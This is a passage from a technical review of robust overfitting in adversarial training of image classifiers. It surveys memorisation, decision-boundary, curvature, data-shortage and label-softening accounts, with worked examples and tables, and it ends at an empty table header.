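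If ten mislabelled points are evenly spaced on a line of length 100 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, the tiny intervals expose 2% of the line. T-shaped regions whose heads extend 5 units to either side of their stems expose all of it. Accuracy on unperturbed data is practically the same in both cases, because the data all lie on the line. This shows how memorising one example could displace the boundary near many others, although the plane is only an illustration.

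The harm a wrong label does also depends on which image has it. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34s on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by people, who mislabelled about 9% and 40% of the images respectively. At the same error rates, human errors reduced robustness less than random ones. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, so they were probably unusual, with few similar images whose classification the wrong labels could affect. This counts against the idea that memorising atypical images is especially damaging, but these networks were trained without attacks, so they had to fit only the images themselves and not the ball of perturbed images around each one.

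### Close in features, far apart in pixels

Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a small network until it fitted as many as it could. When the noise was weak, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels and stayed robust. With stronger noise, it could use the noise to tell examples apart and memorise them. At the highest noise level, clean test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while error under attack rose sharply.

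They also projected the activations of the last hidden layer onto two dimensions. Most of the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples from the same original digit. After 20 iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted all the labels, and there were many more. Two images far apart in pixels can therefore be close together in the features the network uses, and memorising one can make the other easier to attack. A projection of a two-picture problem is weak evidence about photographs, but it is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that training on atypical images brought the classes closer together in the last hidden layer.

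Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects a network partly by not fitting mislabelled examples. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted every training image, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997, of which 994 had randomised labels. However, about 8,100 of the random labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the mislabelled images.

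On CIFAR-10, the training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than average for their class. In another experiment, the data filled circles of different sizes in a plane. Adversarially trained networks left wide margins around the large circles and misclassified some of the small ones. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly, but their decision boundaries passed very close to many of them.

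These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that adversarial training eventually fits even the hardest images under attack. The amount of fitting may explain the difference. Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still misclassified between 3% and 14% of their clean training images, depending on the budget, while Lee and colleagues' network eventually fitted nearly everything. If leaving rare images unfitted protects the boundary around common ones, a network would lose that protection as it memorised the rare images.

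### How the representation changes the boundary

Whether a classifier needs extra decision boundary to memorise an example depends on how it represents its inputs. For their chequerboard example, Sanyal and colleagues prove that every straight line that fits the data is vulnerable to attack, but they guarantee only that the error under attack is at least 0.05%.

Another theorem covers the case where some labels are wrong. Each input is a number within 0.25 of a whole number. Its correct class depends on whether a hidden selection of that whole number's binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If the selection is the last and third-from-last digits, 4 (100 in binary) belongs to the odd class because those digits contain one 1, and 5 (101) belongs to the even class because they contain two.

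Now suppose a training example at 5.1 has the wrong label. A classifier that works with binary digits has to give 5.1 the same label as 5, and choosing different digits would change its answers for many other numbers. The rule that fits the training set best therefore does not fit the wrong label, and it is perfectly accurate and robust for any perturbation budget below 0.25. A classifier built from intervals can fit the wrong label by assigning it to the interval from 5.09 to 5.11. This adds two boundary points, and an attacker can now move the input 5 into the new interval with a step of 0.09. Given enough data, every interval classifier that fits all the labels has at least 10% error under attack, even though its error on unperturbed inputs can be zero.

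In this example, memorisation adds to the decision boundary, and the added boundary lowers robust accuracy on new data, as the hypothesis requires. But each added piece of boundary affects only nearby points, and the harm becomes widespread only because the training points are densely packed on a line. The theorem therefore requires more training data as the perturbation budget shrinks.

A more complex decision boundary can also improve robustness. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the broad categories of CIFAR-100 and another on its 100 narrow classes, then added up the second network's class scores within each broad category. Without any adversarial training, the second network was less vulnerable at every perturbation budget. In a two-dimensional chequerboard-like problem, learning separate subclasses also gave a more complex boundary with wider margins, and adversarial training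 gave the most complex boundary and the widest margins. The effect of complexity seems to depend on whether the boundary follows real differences between images or individual training examples.

### A network that is robust only on its training set

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask why adversarially trained networks remain accurate on clean test images while losing so much accuracy under attack. They assume that the classes are more than 2ε apart and that a network of moderate size classifies clean inputs almost perfectly but is not robust. From this network, $f_{\text{clean}}$, they build another:

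$$f_S(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is in the ball around training image } i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A ReLU network can approximate $f_S$ with about *N* × *D* extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *N* is the number of training images and *D* is the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10, this is about 154 million. The network needs about *D* parameters to measure an input's distance from one training image, and two more units to convert that distance into a signal for whether the input is inside the ball. Kim and colleagues' upper bound for robust memorisation is much larger at high robustness ratios, probably because it includes every possible connection between layers.

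A classifier that is robust on new data can need far more parameters than one that memorises its training examples. Li and Li prove that for some distributions that satisfy their assumptions, a network needs at least exponentially many parameters in *D* to avoid a substantial robust test error. They suggest that adversarial training ends in memorisation because memorising takes so many fewer parameters. As with Nakkiran's construction, the lower bound concerns the worst case and may not apply to photographs.

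In $f_S$, however, memorisation adds up to 50,000 separate pockets to the decision boundary without making new images easier to attack. The network differs from $f_{\text{clean}}$ only inside the training balls, and on CIFAR-10 no allowed perturbation can move a test image into the ball around a training image of another class. Its robust test accuracy therefore matches that of $f_{\text{clean}}$, except on test images that are very close to a training image of their own class.

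The construction also predicts too little robustness on new data. An ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and $f_S$ would have no more. Rice and colleagues' network still had 48.6% at the end of training, so real networks evidently learn a partly robust rule as well as memorising examples.

Li and Li adversarially trained networks of different widths. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, networks up to eight times the original width gave every image the same class and reached only 11.7% robust training accuracy. At 12 times the width, robust training accuracy was 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 64.2% for the narrowest Wide ResNet-34 to 99.6% for one ten times as wide. As width increased, the robust generalisation gap stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed in the widest networks. The rise in training accuracy is consistent with robust memorisation needing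 extra parameters. The later narrowing suggests that large networks use some of their capacity for more than memorising.

### How training reaches memorisation

Li and Li analyse a two-layer network on artificial data to show how training could arrive at such a solution. Each input consists of several patches, one of which contains a signal, $\alpha y w^*$, where *y* is the label (+1 or −1), $w^*$ is a fixed direction and α is the signal's strength. The other patches contain random noise with no component along $w^*$. The attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$, by up to ε, which is slightly less than α.

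The network compares every patch with its filters and raises the results to an odd power *q*, such as 3. Let *U* measure how strongly the filters respond to $w^*$, and let $V_i$ measure how strongly they respond to the noise in training example *i*, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. Up to a constant factor, the network's score for the correct label is

$$\underbrace{\alpha^q\, U + V_i}_{\text{without an attack}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{(\alpha - \varepsilon)^q\, U + V_i}_{\text{under the strongest attack}}$$

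With *q* = 3 and a budget of 0.9α, the attack cuts the signal's contribution to a thousandth. Training minimises a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, and it passes through three stages:

1. The response to the signal grows first. All the examples share the signal, so their gradients add up, whereas each noise pattern occurs in only one example. This stage ends when $\alpha^q U$ is large enough to classify clean inputs correctly.
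2. Growth of the signal response then almost stops. The clean loss is already low, and the adversarial loss hardly depends on *U*, because so little of the signal survives the attack.
3. The response to each example's noise keeps growing, slowly at first and then faster, until $V_i$ is large enough to classify the attacked example correctly.

By the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero. But robust test error is close to one half or higher, because the network has learnt noise patterns that do not recur in new examples.

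In this model, a filter that responds only to $w^*$ would be perfectly robust, since the noise has no component in that direction and the attack cannot reverse the signal. The difficulty of a robust rule therefore cannot explain why the network memorises. The network fails to learn such a filter strongly enough because the attack removes most of what would push training towards it. Li and Li's arguments about size and about training thus give different reasons for the same outcome.

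The three stages appeared in the expected order in a simulation with 20 training examples and patches of 100 values. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training examples with and without an attack, 98.5% on clean test examples and 17.5% on attacked ones. But the attack budget and the signal strength were both 10, so an attacker could erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have done better than chance on attacked test examples. The simulation therefore illustrates how a network memorises, but it can't show that training missed a robust solution.

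### From a gap to a decline

Li and Li's results explain why robust accuracy can be much higher on training data than on test data, but not why robust test accuracy declines late in training. Their theorem describes only the network at the end of training, so a network that was never robust on new data would also satisfy it.

A linear version of the same data shows how robust accuracy could decline. The network has one filter, and its score is the sum of the filter's responses to all patches. Suppose it has learnt the signal, which contributes 1 to the correct score on a clean input and 0.1 after an attack with a budget of 0.9α. It then classifies every attacked test example correctly. But the loss at a score of 0.1 is still high, so training continues, and the network adds enough of each training example's noise pattern to its filter to raise that example's score by about 1.

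These additions also affect new examples. Each memorised pattern overlaps slightly, and at random, with the noise in a new example. With *N* training examples and patches of *d* values, the overlaps add up to a random term with a standard deviation of √(*N*/*d*), which is 0.45 for 20 examples and 100 values. Accuracy on new examples becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.45}\right) \approx 99\% \text{ without an attack,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.45}\right) \approx 59\% \text{ with one,}$$

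where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Robust test accuracy has fallen from 100% to 59%, while clean accuracy has barely changed.

Memorisation can lower robust accuracy even when no test example is near a training example, because every memorised pattern changes the score of every input. The boundary stays a flat plane, and memorisation only tilts it. Memorisation does harm in a similar way in Lee and colleagues' model, but there the hard examples all share one memorisation feature, whereas here each example has its own. Memorisation does not make the boundary more complex in either model.

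Real networks may also lose useful features as memorisation proceeds. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that networks rely more on features shared by several classes when they are most robust than when they are overfitted. In that account, training gradually replaces these features with class-specific ones because this lowers the robust training loss. The change would reduce robust accuracy on test images wherever they lie, but it could happen without the network memorising particular images.

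### Interpolation with and without label noise

In learning theory, interpolation means fitting the training set exactly. Much of the theory on interpolation and robustness concerns regression, where the output is a number, so there is no decision boundary. This work can still show whether exact fitting makes predictions fragile, and whether it does so only when some labels are wrong.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression with noisy labels and many more dimensions than examples. It analyses the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. Under conditions known to make interpolation harmless on clean data, this vector's ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, but its error under any fixed ℓ2 attack budget goes to infinity. To fit the noise, the weights must become large in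 many directions along which the data hardly vary. New inputs hardly vary along them either, so clean predictions stay accurate, but an attacker can move an input along these directions and change the prediction sharply. Under further conditions, no strength of penalty on large weights makes both errors small.

The result extends beyond linear models. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that no method that fits noisy data exactly can achieve the best possible robustness for smooth functions. The paper's lower bound contains an extra term for the largest labelling error among the training points within an attacker's reach. More training data put more points within reach, so robustness can get worse as the dataset grows. The argument again depends on training points being within reach, so it barely applies to data such as images,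 where the points are far apart.

However, fitting noisy labels exactly is not always harmful. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still come close to the best possible clean and robust error if the perturbations are moderate.

The labels in robust overfitting are mostly correct, so the noise-free case is more relevant. Hao and Zhang ask whether the error under attack grows without limit. They observe that, without label noise, their interpolating solution is always robust, because its weight vector is a projection of the true one and cannot be longer. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) ask whether the error would be lower if the model stopped short of fitting the data exactly,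 so their findings need not conflict with Hao and Zhang's.

For linear regression, Donhauser and colleagues split the error in the weights into a part *a* along the true weight vector and a part *b* at right angles to it. The attacker may move inputs only at right angles to the true vector, so that the correct answer never changes. The expected squared error under attack is

$$a^2 + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\; b^2\,(a^2 + b^2)}$$

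Without an attack, both parts count equally. An attack makes *b* more costly, so it can be worth accepting a larger *a* to reduce it. Suppose that there are twice as many dimensions as examples, that both numbers are large and that the true vector has length 1. Shrinking the interpolating weights by a quarter, a crude substitute for the penalty that Donhauser and colleagues use, has the following effect at ε = 0.4:

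| Weights | *a*² | *b*² | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Shrunk by a quarter | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The model that does not quite fit its training data is slightly less accurate on clean inputs but more accurate on adversarial ones, even though every label is correct.

Donhauser and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ℓ∞ perturbations, with 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions and a true rule that depends on a single coordinate. Robust test error was lowest with a substantial penalty on the weights and rose as the penalty shrank, even after robust training accuracy had reached 100%. Without a penalty, robust test error also rose when training continued for too long. Ordinary perturbations of this size push about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which effectively gives them wrong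 labels. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with perturbations that never cross the boundary, and found almost the same overfitting.

They attribute the effect to how the penalty changes which margin training maximises. With a strong penalty, training favours a large average margin over the examples. As the penalty vanishes, training maximises the smallest margin instead, so the examples hardest to fit determine the solution. Raising their margins spreads the classifier's weight over many irrelevant coordinates, all of which an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit at once. In one experiment, flipping enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible lowered the robust test error of a classifier trained without a penalty, although a well-chosen penalty lowered it more.

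This is the closest theoretical match to the finding that robust accuracy falls while a network fits its hard examples. It involves no wrong labels, and the boundary is always flat because the classifier is linear. The match is incomplete because stopping early also reduced clean test error in these simulations, whereas in Rice and colleagues' run that error was slightly lower at the end than at the most robust checkpoint. Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping improved robust accuracy in small neural networks trained to tell 1s from 3s on a cleaned version of MNIST, but their proofs cover only linear models.

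## Other explanations of the late decline

A network may lose robustness by memorising its training images, but cutting the learning rate also changes training in other ways that could reduce robustness. Any explanation must be consistent with the network keeping its clean accuracy, which Lee and Chung confirmed by comparing the best and last checkpoints on individual test images. They think memorised noise distorts the decision boundary, but the result would be the same if the boundary moved closer to the images without bending.

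### Sharper directions in weight space

In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2024; latest version 2026) look for the cause in the network's weights. Each training update uses a random batch of images, so repeating a run would give a slightly different network. Xu and Zhang treat the possible networks at a given epoch as a cloud of points in weight space, where each point is one setting of all the weights.

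A PAC-Bayes bound limits how badly such a cloud can do on new data. It compares the cloud *Q* with a reference cloud *P*, chosen without looking at the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{loss on new data}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{loss on training data}] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \text{constant}$$

Both losses are measured under attack, and β is a constant of about 224 for CIFAR-10. The KL divergence is large when *Q* is far from *P* or much narrower than *P*. Choosing a narrow *Q* takes a lot of information from the training examples, which leaves more room for overfitting.

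If the training loss is roughly quadratic around the centre of the cloud, the cloud's spread adds ½Σλᵢσᵢ² to the average training loss. Here λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction *i* in weight space, and σᵢ² is the variance of the weights along it. In a steep valley, a wide cloud includes many networks partway up the sides. Once training has settled at a constant learning rate η,

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

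where κ is the momentum (0.9 here) and γᵢ is the variance in the gradient caused by random batches. Training is stable only where λᵢ is below 2(1+κ)/η. Xu and Zhang derive the following sequence from this:

1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on curvature is 38, and the robust training loss levels off.
2. The cut to 0.01 shrinks the variance of the weights about tenfold, before the curvature or the gradient noise has had time to change. The bound falls, and robust test accuracy jumps.
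3. The limit on curvature is now 380, so training can enter sharper directions, where the robust training loss is lower. Curvature and gradient noise grow, and the bound rises again.

Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training needs these sharp directions. For a small budget ε, the adversarial loss is roughly the clean loss plus ε times its slope with respect to the image. Keeping that slope small on every image makes the loss sensitive to some combinations of weights.

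They tested the explanation by training a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and estimating the 20 largest curvatures at each epoch. Between the learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold, while robust test error grew. Curvature continued to rise after the second cut. In ordinary training, it rose after the first cut but fell almost to zero after the second.

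These measurements fit the sequence, but curvature has a smaller role in the formula than one might expect. For a direction with curvature 10 and gradient noise 1, the cut reduces λᵢσᵢ² from 0.68 to 0.05. Quadrupling the curvature and doubling the noise then raises it to 0.11, but quadrupling the curvature alone would raise it by only 9%. The cloud is narrower in sharper directions, which cancels most of the effect of the higher curvature, so the later rise comes mainly from gradient noise.

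Xu and Zhang compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 images and found that the late decline was worse with larger batches, even though larger batches reduce gradient noise and should therefore help. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which grows as the variance shrinks. The explanation thus relies on growing variance in one experiment and shrinking variance in another. The second learning-rate cut poses a similar problem, because it shrank the variance term again but robust test accuracy kept falling.

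The size of the KL penalty is also uncertain. A tenfold fall in variance adds about 0.005 per direction, or 0.1 for the 20 directions measured. If all the network's roughly 11 million weights behaved the same way, the penalty would grow by more than 50,000, and the bound would be useless for a loss of around 1. Xu and Zhang use the measured terms only to follow trends.

Their formulas assume gradient descent with momentum, but the decline isn't specific to that method. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports it in several runs with Muon, an optimiser that makes each layer's update matrix orthogonal.

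This account concerns the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, not the shape of the decision boundary. For example, a linear classifier's boundary is flat whatever its weights are, but for an input of length 10, the curvature of its loss in weight space is 25 when the score is 0 and about 0.7 when the score is 5. The measurements therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that the boundary becomes more complex. They don't rule out memorisation either, because a network may fit individual images by moving into sharper directions. Xu and Zhang did not measure which images the network fitted as curvature rose.

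### An imbalance between training and attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, describe adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which perturbs the images. At a high learning rate the two are balanced, and robust accuracy levels off. Cutting the learning rate lets the trainer fit finer details, including patterns the attacker has added.

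Their main experiment varied the learning rate. Without a cut in the rate, robust test accuracy did not decline by the end of training. When they cut the rate, the decline began immediately, regardless of the epoch they chose. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, made the decline worse. However, Rice and colleagues' result on SVHN suggests that the low rate matters more than the cut.

Wang and colleagues also propose how fitting the training images could harm new ones. Suppose that the two classes are cats and dogs:

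1. Before the cut, the attacker adds fragile dog patterns to a training picture of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog.
2. After the cut, the network learns to classify the perturbed picture as a cat, and so learns to associate some dog patterns with cats.
3. An attacker can now make the network misclassify a new picture of a dog by adding dog patterns, which are easier to find from a dog picture than cat patterns are.

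To test the second step, they saved perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on them. The later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a learning-rate cut and most of them correctly with one, but robustness on test images did not improve with the cut. This is good evidence that the network memorises difficult perturbed images after the cut.

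The third step leads to the more unusual prediction that if the network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the cut, it should more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It strengthened after the cut and stayed close to zero when there was no cut. Adversarial examples made from test images also contained fewer and fewer patterns of the class the network mistook them for.

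The correlation between classes has a simpler possible explanation. The network may fit the difficult cats by moving its boundary towards the dogs, which would leave more test dogs within the attacker's reach even if the network had learnt no false association. The declining share of target-class patterns is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Wang and colleagues also varied the attack's perturbation budget from 0 to 20/255. The late decline grew as the budget rose to about 10/255, then shrank at larger budgets. They argue that a weak attack adds few fragile patterns to memorise, and that a very strong one prevents the network from memorising such patterns. Yu, Han and colleagues had tested budgets only up to 10/255, so they could not have seen the decline shrink.

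This account is a version of the memorisation hypothesis that adds a reason for the timing and a way for the harm to spread. Wang and colleagues say that the trainer memorises fragile patterns by drawing more complex local boundaries, but they did not measure the boundary.

### Training on examples with a low loss

Yu, Han and colleagues attribute the late decline to training images that the network already fits well. They noticed that with a small perturbation budget, robust overfitting does not occur and most perturbed training images have a low loss. With a large budget, many have a low loss and many have a high loss, so either group could be responsible for the decline.

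As described earlier, the decline disappeared when they removed the low-loss images but not when they removed the high-loss ones. The comparison was uneven because they removed low-loss images from the start of training but high-loss images only later, to keep training stable. They also found that most of the decline came from images whose loss became low after the learning-rate cut, which partly makes up for this unevenness.

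Yu, Han and colleagues attribute the decline to further training on these weakly attacked images, but each low-loss image has little influence on the weights. An image with a loss of 0.1 has a correct-class probability of 90%, so its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is about an eighth as large as for an image with a loss of 1.5. Low-loss images can do much harm only if there are many of them or their gradients point in similar directions.

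The removal experiment does not rule out memorisation, since the network may have only just memorised these images. Dong and colleagues' account starts from high-loss images, but both accounts may describe the same images at different times, because an image can have a high loss at epoch 90 and a low one at epoch 150.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) gives some support to this reading. It combines the remedies derived from the two accounts, perturbing the weights to stop the network from fitting low-loss images too closely and making the training targets less confident. Using both did not give higher robust accuracy than perturbing the weights alone, as one would expect if both prevent the same close fitting. The thesis *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* continues the work on low-loss images and traces the decline to the natural images.

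### Perturbed images that become harder to learn

The attack depends on the current network, so the perturbed images change throughout training. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, asked whether these images also become harder to learn. They used the network saved at each of several checkpoints to perturb every training and test image. For each checkpoint, they then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without any further attack, and tested it on the perturbed test images.

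On CIFAR-10, the new networks' average test error rose from 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% for the 120th, as robust overfitting began in the original network. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, where the original network did not overfit, the error stayed low. Training the original network with stronger weight decay reduced both its robust generalisation gap and the new networks' error.

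The new networks did not inherit any weights, so the original network's position in weight space cannot alone explain the rise. The late perturbations must themselves be harder to learn. The low early error may be misleading, though, because the attack uses the correct label. If early perturbations are similar within each class, a new network can use them as a clue to that label. Losing this clue could explain part of the rise, but the later error is still far above the roughly 4% that ordinary networks reach on clean images.

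Tian and Mao attribute the difficulty to what they call local dispersion. They add random noise to an image *x* twice, run the attack *A* from each starting point, and measure how far apart the results are:

$$D(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|A(x+\rho) - A(x+\rho')\|_2^2$$

where ρ and ρ′ are the two random changes. They prove that the new network's generalisation gap on *m* perturbed images is at most

$$\frac{2K}{\sqrt{m}}\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D]} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\Big) + \text{a term that does not depend on the attack}$$

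where *K* limits how fast the loss changes with the image and *d* is the number of values in an image. If perturbed versions of similar images stay close together, a network that has learnt one can more easily classify another. However, √𝔼[*D*] can never exceed √2 times ε√*d*, so for a fixed *K* the bound can grow by a factor of at most 2.4. The measured error grew more than sixfold, so the theorem doesn't explain the size of the effect.

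Dispersion rose during training on both CIFAR datasets. The perturbed images also moved closer to the originals on average, while the angles between them widened. Tian and Mao conjecture that the boundary becomes more complex as the network memorises perturbed images, so that attacks from nearby starting points go in different directions. With a linear classifier, by contrast, every attack pushes a given pixel value in the same direction. Ten steps of 2/255 can cross the whole ball, which is 16/255 wide, so every attack ends at the same corner and the dispersion is zero.

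Rising dispersion is suggestive evidence about the boundary, but it can have other causes. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny change from positive to negative reverses a full step. If many signs flip during an attack, those pixel values move back and forth instead of reaching the edge of the ball. That could spread the perturbed images out and keep them closer to the original. A flip means that the slope of the loss has changed direction, which can happen without much change in the boundary.

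Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the sign function used in the attack. The sign function is unlikely to be the whole cause, because robust accuracy also falls late in training under ℓ2 attacks, which normally rescale the gradient instead of taking its sign. In Yu, Han and colleagues' ℓ2 runs with a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by 3.4 points, compared with 7.9 points under ℓ∞.

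### Too few examples

A shortage of training data could explain why robust accuracy is so much lower on new images than on training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres in *d* dimensions. One example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but for robustness under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, every learning method needs at least ε²√*d* examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

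A simple classifier shows why. Let the centres have coordinates of +1 or −1, and use the average of the training examples, with the signs of one class reversed, as the weights. Noise in the examples leaves random errors in the weights. On a clean input these errors mostly cancel, but an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them at once. With 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 and a budget of 0.5, the results are approximately:

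| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 2% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and a classifier that rounds its inputs can be robust after training on one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that robustness is similarly easier on MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 47% robust test accuracy, about 50 points below its robust training accuracy.

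A shortage of data would lead to a gap like this, but it does not explain why the gap widens when it does. The training set is the same before and after the learning-rate cut, and it was large enough to produce the more robust early checkpoint. Schmidt and colleagues' theory therefore complements the memorisation hypothesis. If there are too few examples to determine a robust rule, a network may have to memorise some of them to lower its training loss further.

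### Where the accounts disagree

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they lead to different expectations about the following observations:

- Robust test accuracy did not decline when Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate high. The learning-dynamics and imbalance accounts both predict this, whereas a shortage of data gives no reason for the learning rate to matter.
- Removing low-loss images stopped the decline, while removing high-loss ones did not. This favours Yu, Han and colleagues' account over one in which a few very hard images cause all the harm. Yet Lee and colleagues closed about half of the gap by removing the hardest tenth of the training set, which is difficult to explain if only easy images matter.
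- The decline was greatest at a budget of about 10/255. Wang and colleagues' account predicts a peak. If unsuitable labels were the cause, larger budgets should make the decline worse for as long as the network can still fit those labels.
- Larger batches made the decline worse. In Xu and Zhang's account, less gradient noise lowers the variance term but raises the KL penalty, so the prediction depends on which effect is larger.
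- New networks generalised poorly when they trained on late perturbations. Tian and Mao's account predicts this, but an explanation based only on the original network's weights does not.
- Errors on attacked test images became more symmetrical between pairs of classes after the learning-rate cut. Wang and colleagues predicted this from false associations between patterns and classes, while the accounts based on weight-space curvature, dispersion and sample size make no prediction about particular pairs.

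## What happens when memorisation or curvature is reduced

Researchers have proposed many remedies for robust overfitting, and each can also help test what causes it. If memorising hard images causes the late decline in robust test accuracy, preventing the memorisation should prevent the decline. Keeping the boundary flat should also work if the harm comes from increased curvature, even in a network that fits its whole training set. A complete test would measure the decline, the fit to the training images and the shape of the boundary. The comparisons below usually report the decline and often the fit, but none reports the shape of the boundary.

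### Softer labels

Temporal ensembling, Dong and colleagues' remedy for overconfident one-hot labels, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean training image and updates it every epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \eta = 0.9$$

Training then penalises predictions on the perturbed image that stray from this average:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat{p}_i\big\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

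Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight *w* rises gradually to 30. With two classes and the full weight, if an image's average gives the correct class 0.40, the loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 0.42. If the average is 0.95, the loss is lowest at 0.96. The network can therefore stay confident about easy images but gains little by becoming confident about an image it has long been unsure of.

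Dong and colleagues compared this with other remedies on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Label smoothing moves a fixed share of each label's probability to the other classes. Self-adaptive training uses a running average of the network's predictions as the label. Distillation trains the network to match another network's predictions, and was combined here with averaging the weights over training. In co-teaching, two networks select training examples for each other.

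| Training method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | AutoAttack, final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.64% | 44.92% | 41.84% | 84.82% |
| Label smoothing | 53.70% | 48.90% | 44.39% | 85.16% |
| Co-teaching | 51.27% | 50.52% | 48.49% | 82.22% |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79% | 54.83% | 49.62% | 82.79% |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.81% | 53.31% | 49.73% | 81.86% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 54.89% | 53.80% | 49.83% | 85.26% |

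Temporal ensembling reduced the late decline in accuracy under PGD-10 from 7.72 points to 0.96, while plain label smoothing reduced it only to 4.80. Temporal ensembling also lowered final clean accuracy by two points. Self-adaptive training and distillation had slightly higher final accuracy under AutoAttack, so the results support using soft targets that differ between images, rather than temporal ensembling in particular.

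*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* reports that at the end of ordinary PGD-AT, more than 40% of the training images had a loss below 0.5, which corresponds to a correct-class probability above 61%. Temporal ensembling reduced that share. But it failed on SVHN, where robust accuracy fell from 53.2% to 44.2%, much as it did without temporal ensembling. The paper attributes this failure to the network having fitted the SVHN images confidently before the penalty took effect. Dong and colleagues had cut the SVHN decline from 7.5 points to 0.7, so success probably depends on starting the penalty before the network has memorised the labels.

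### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues soften the labels of hard images most. They count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image during the first 90 epochs and rescale the counts to a difficulty $s_i$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the target probability for the labelled class is

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. The constant λ is the target for the hardest image. If λ is 0.5 and the counts run from 0 to 90, an image that the network got wrong in 60 epochs has a target of 0.67, while the easiest image keeps its one-hot label.

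The comparison with uniform smoothing is unusually well controlled because Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same average amount of smoothing. They applied each method to a WRN-28-10 from epoch 90 and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack, which is stronger than PGD.

| Change from epoch 90 | Clean, PGD-AT | Robust, PGD-AT | Clean, TRADES | Robust, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
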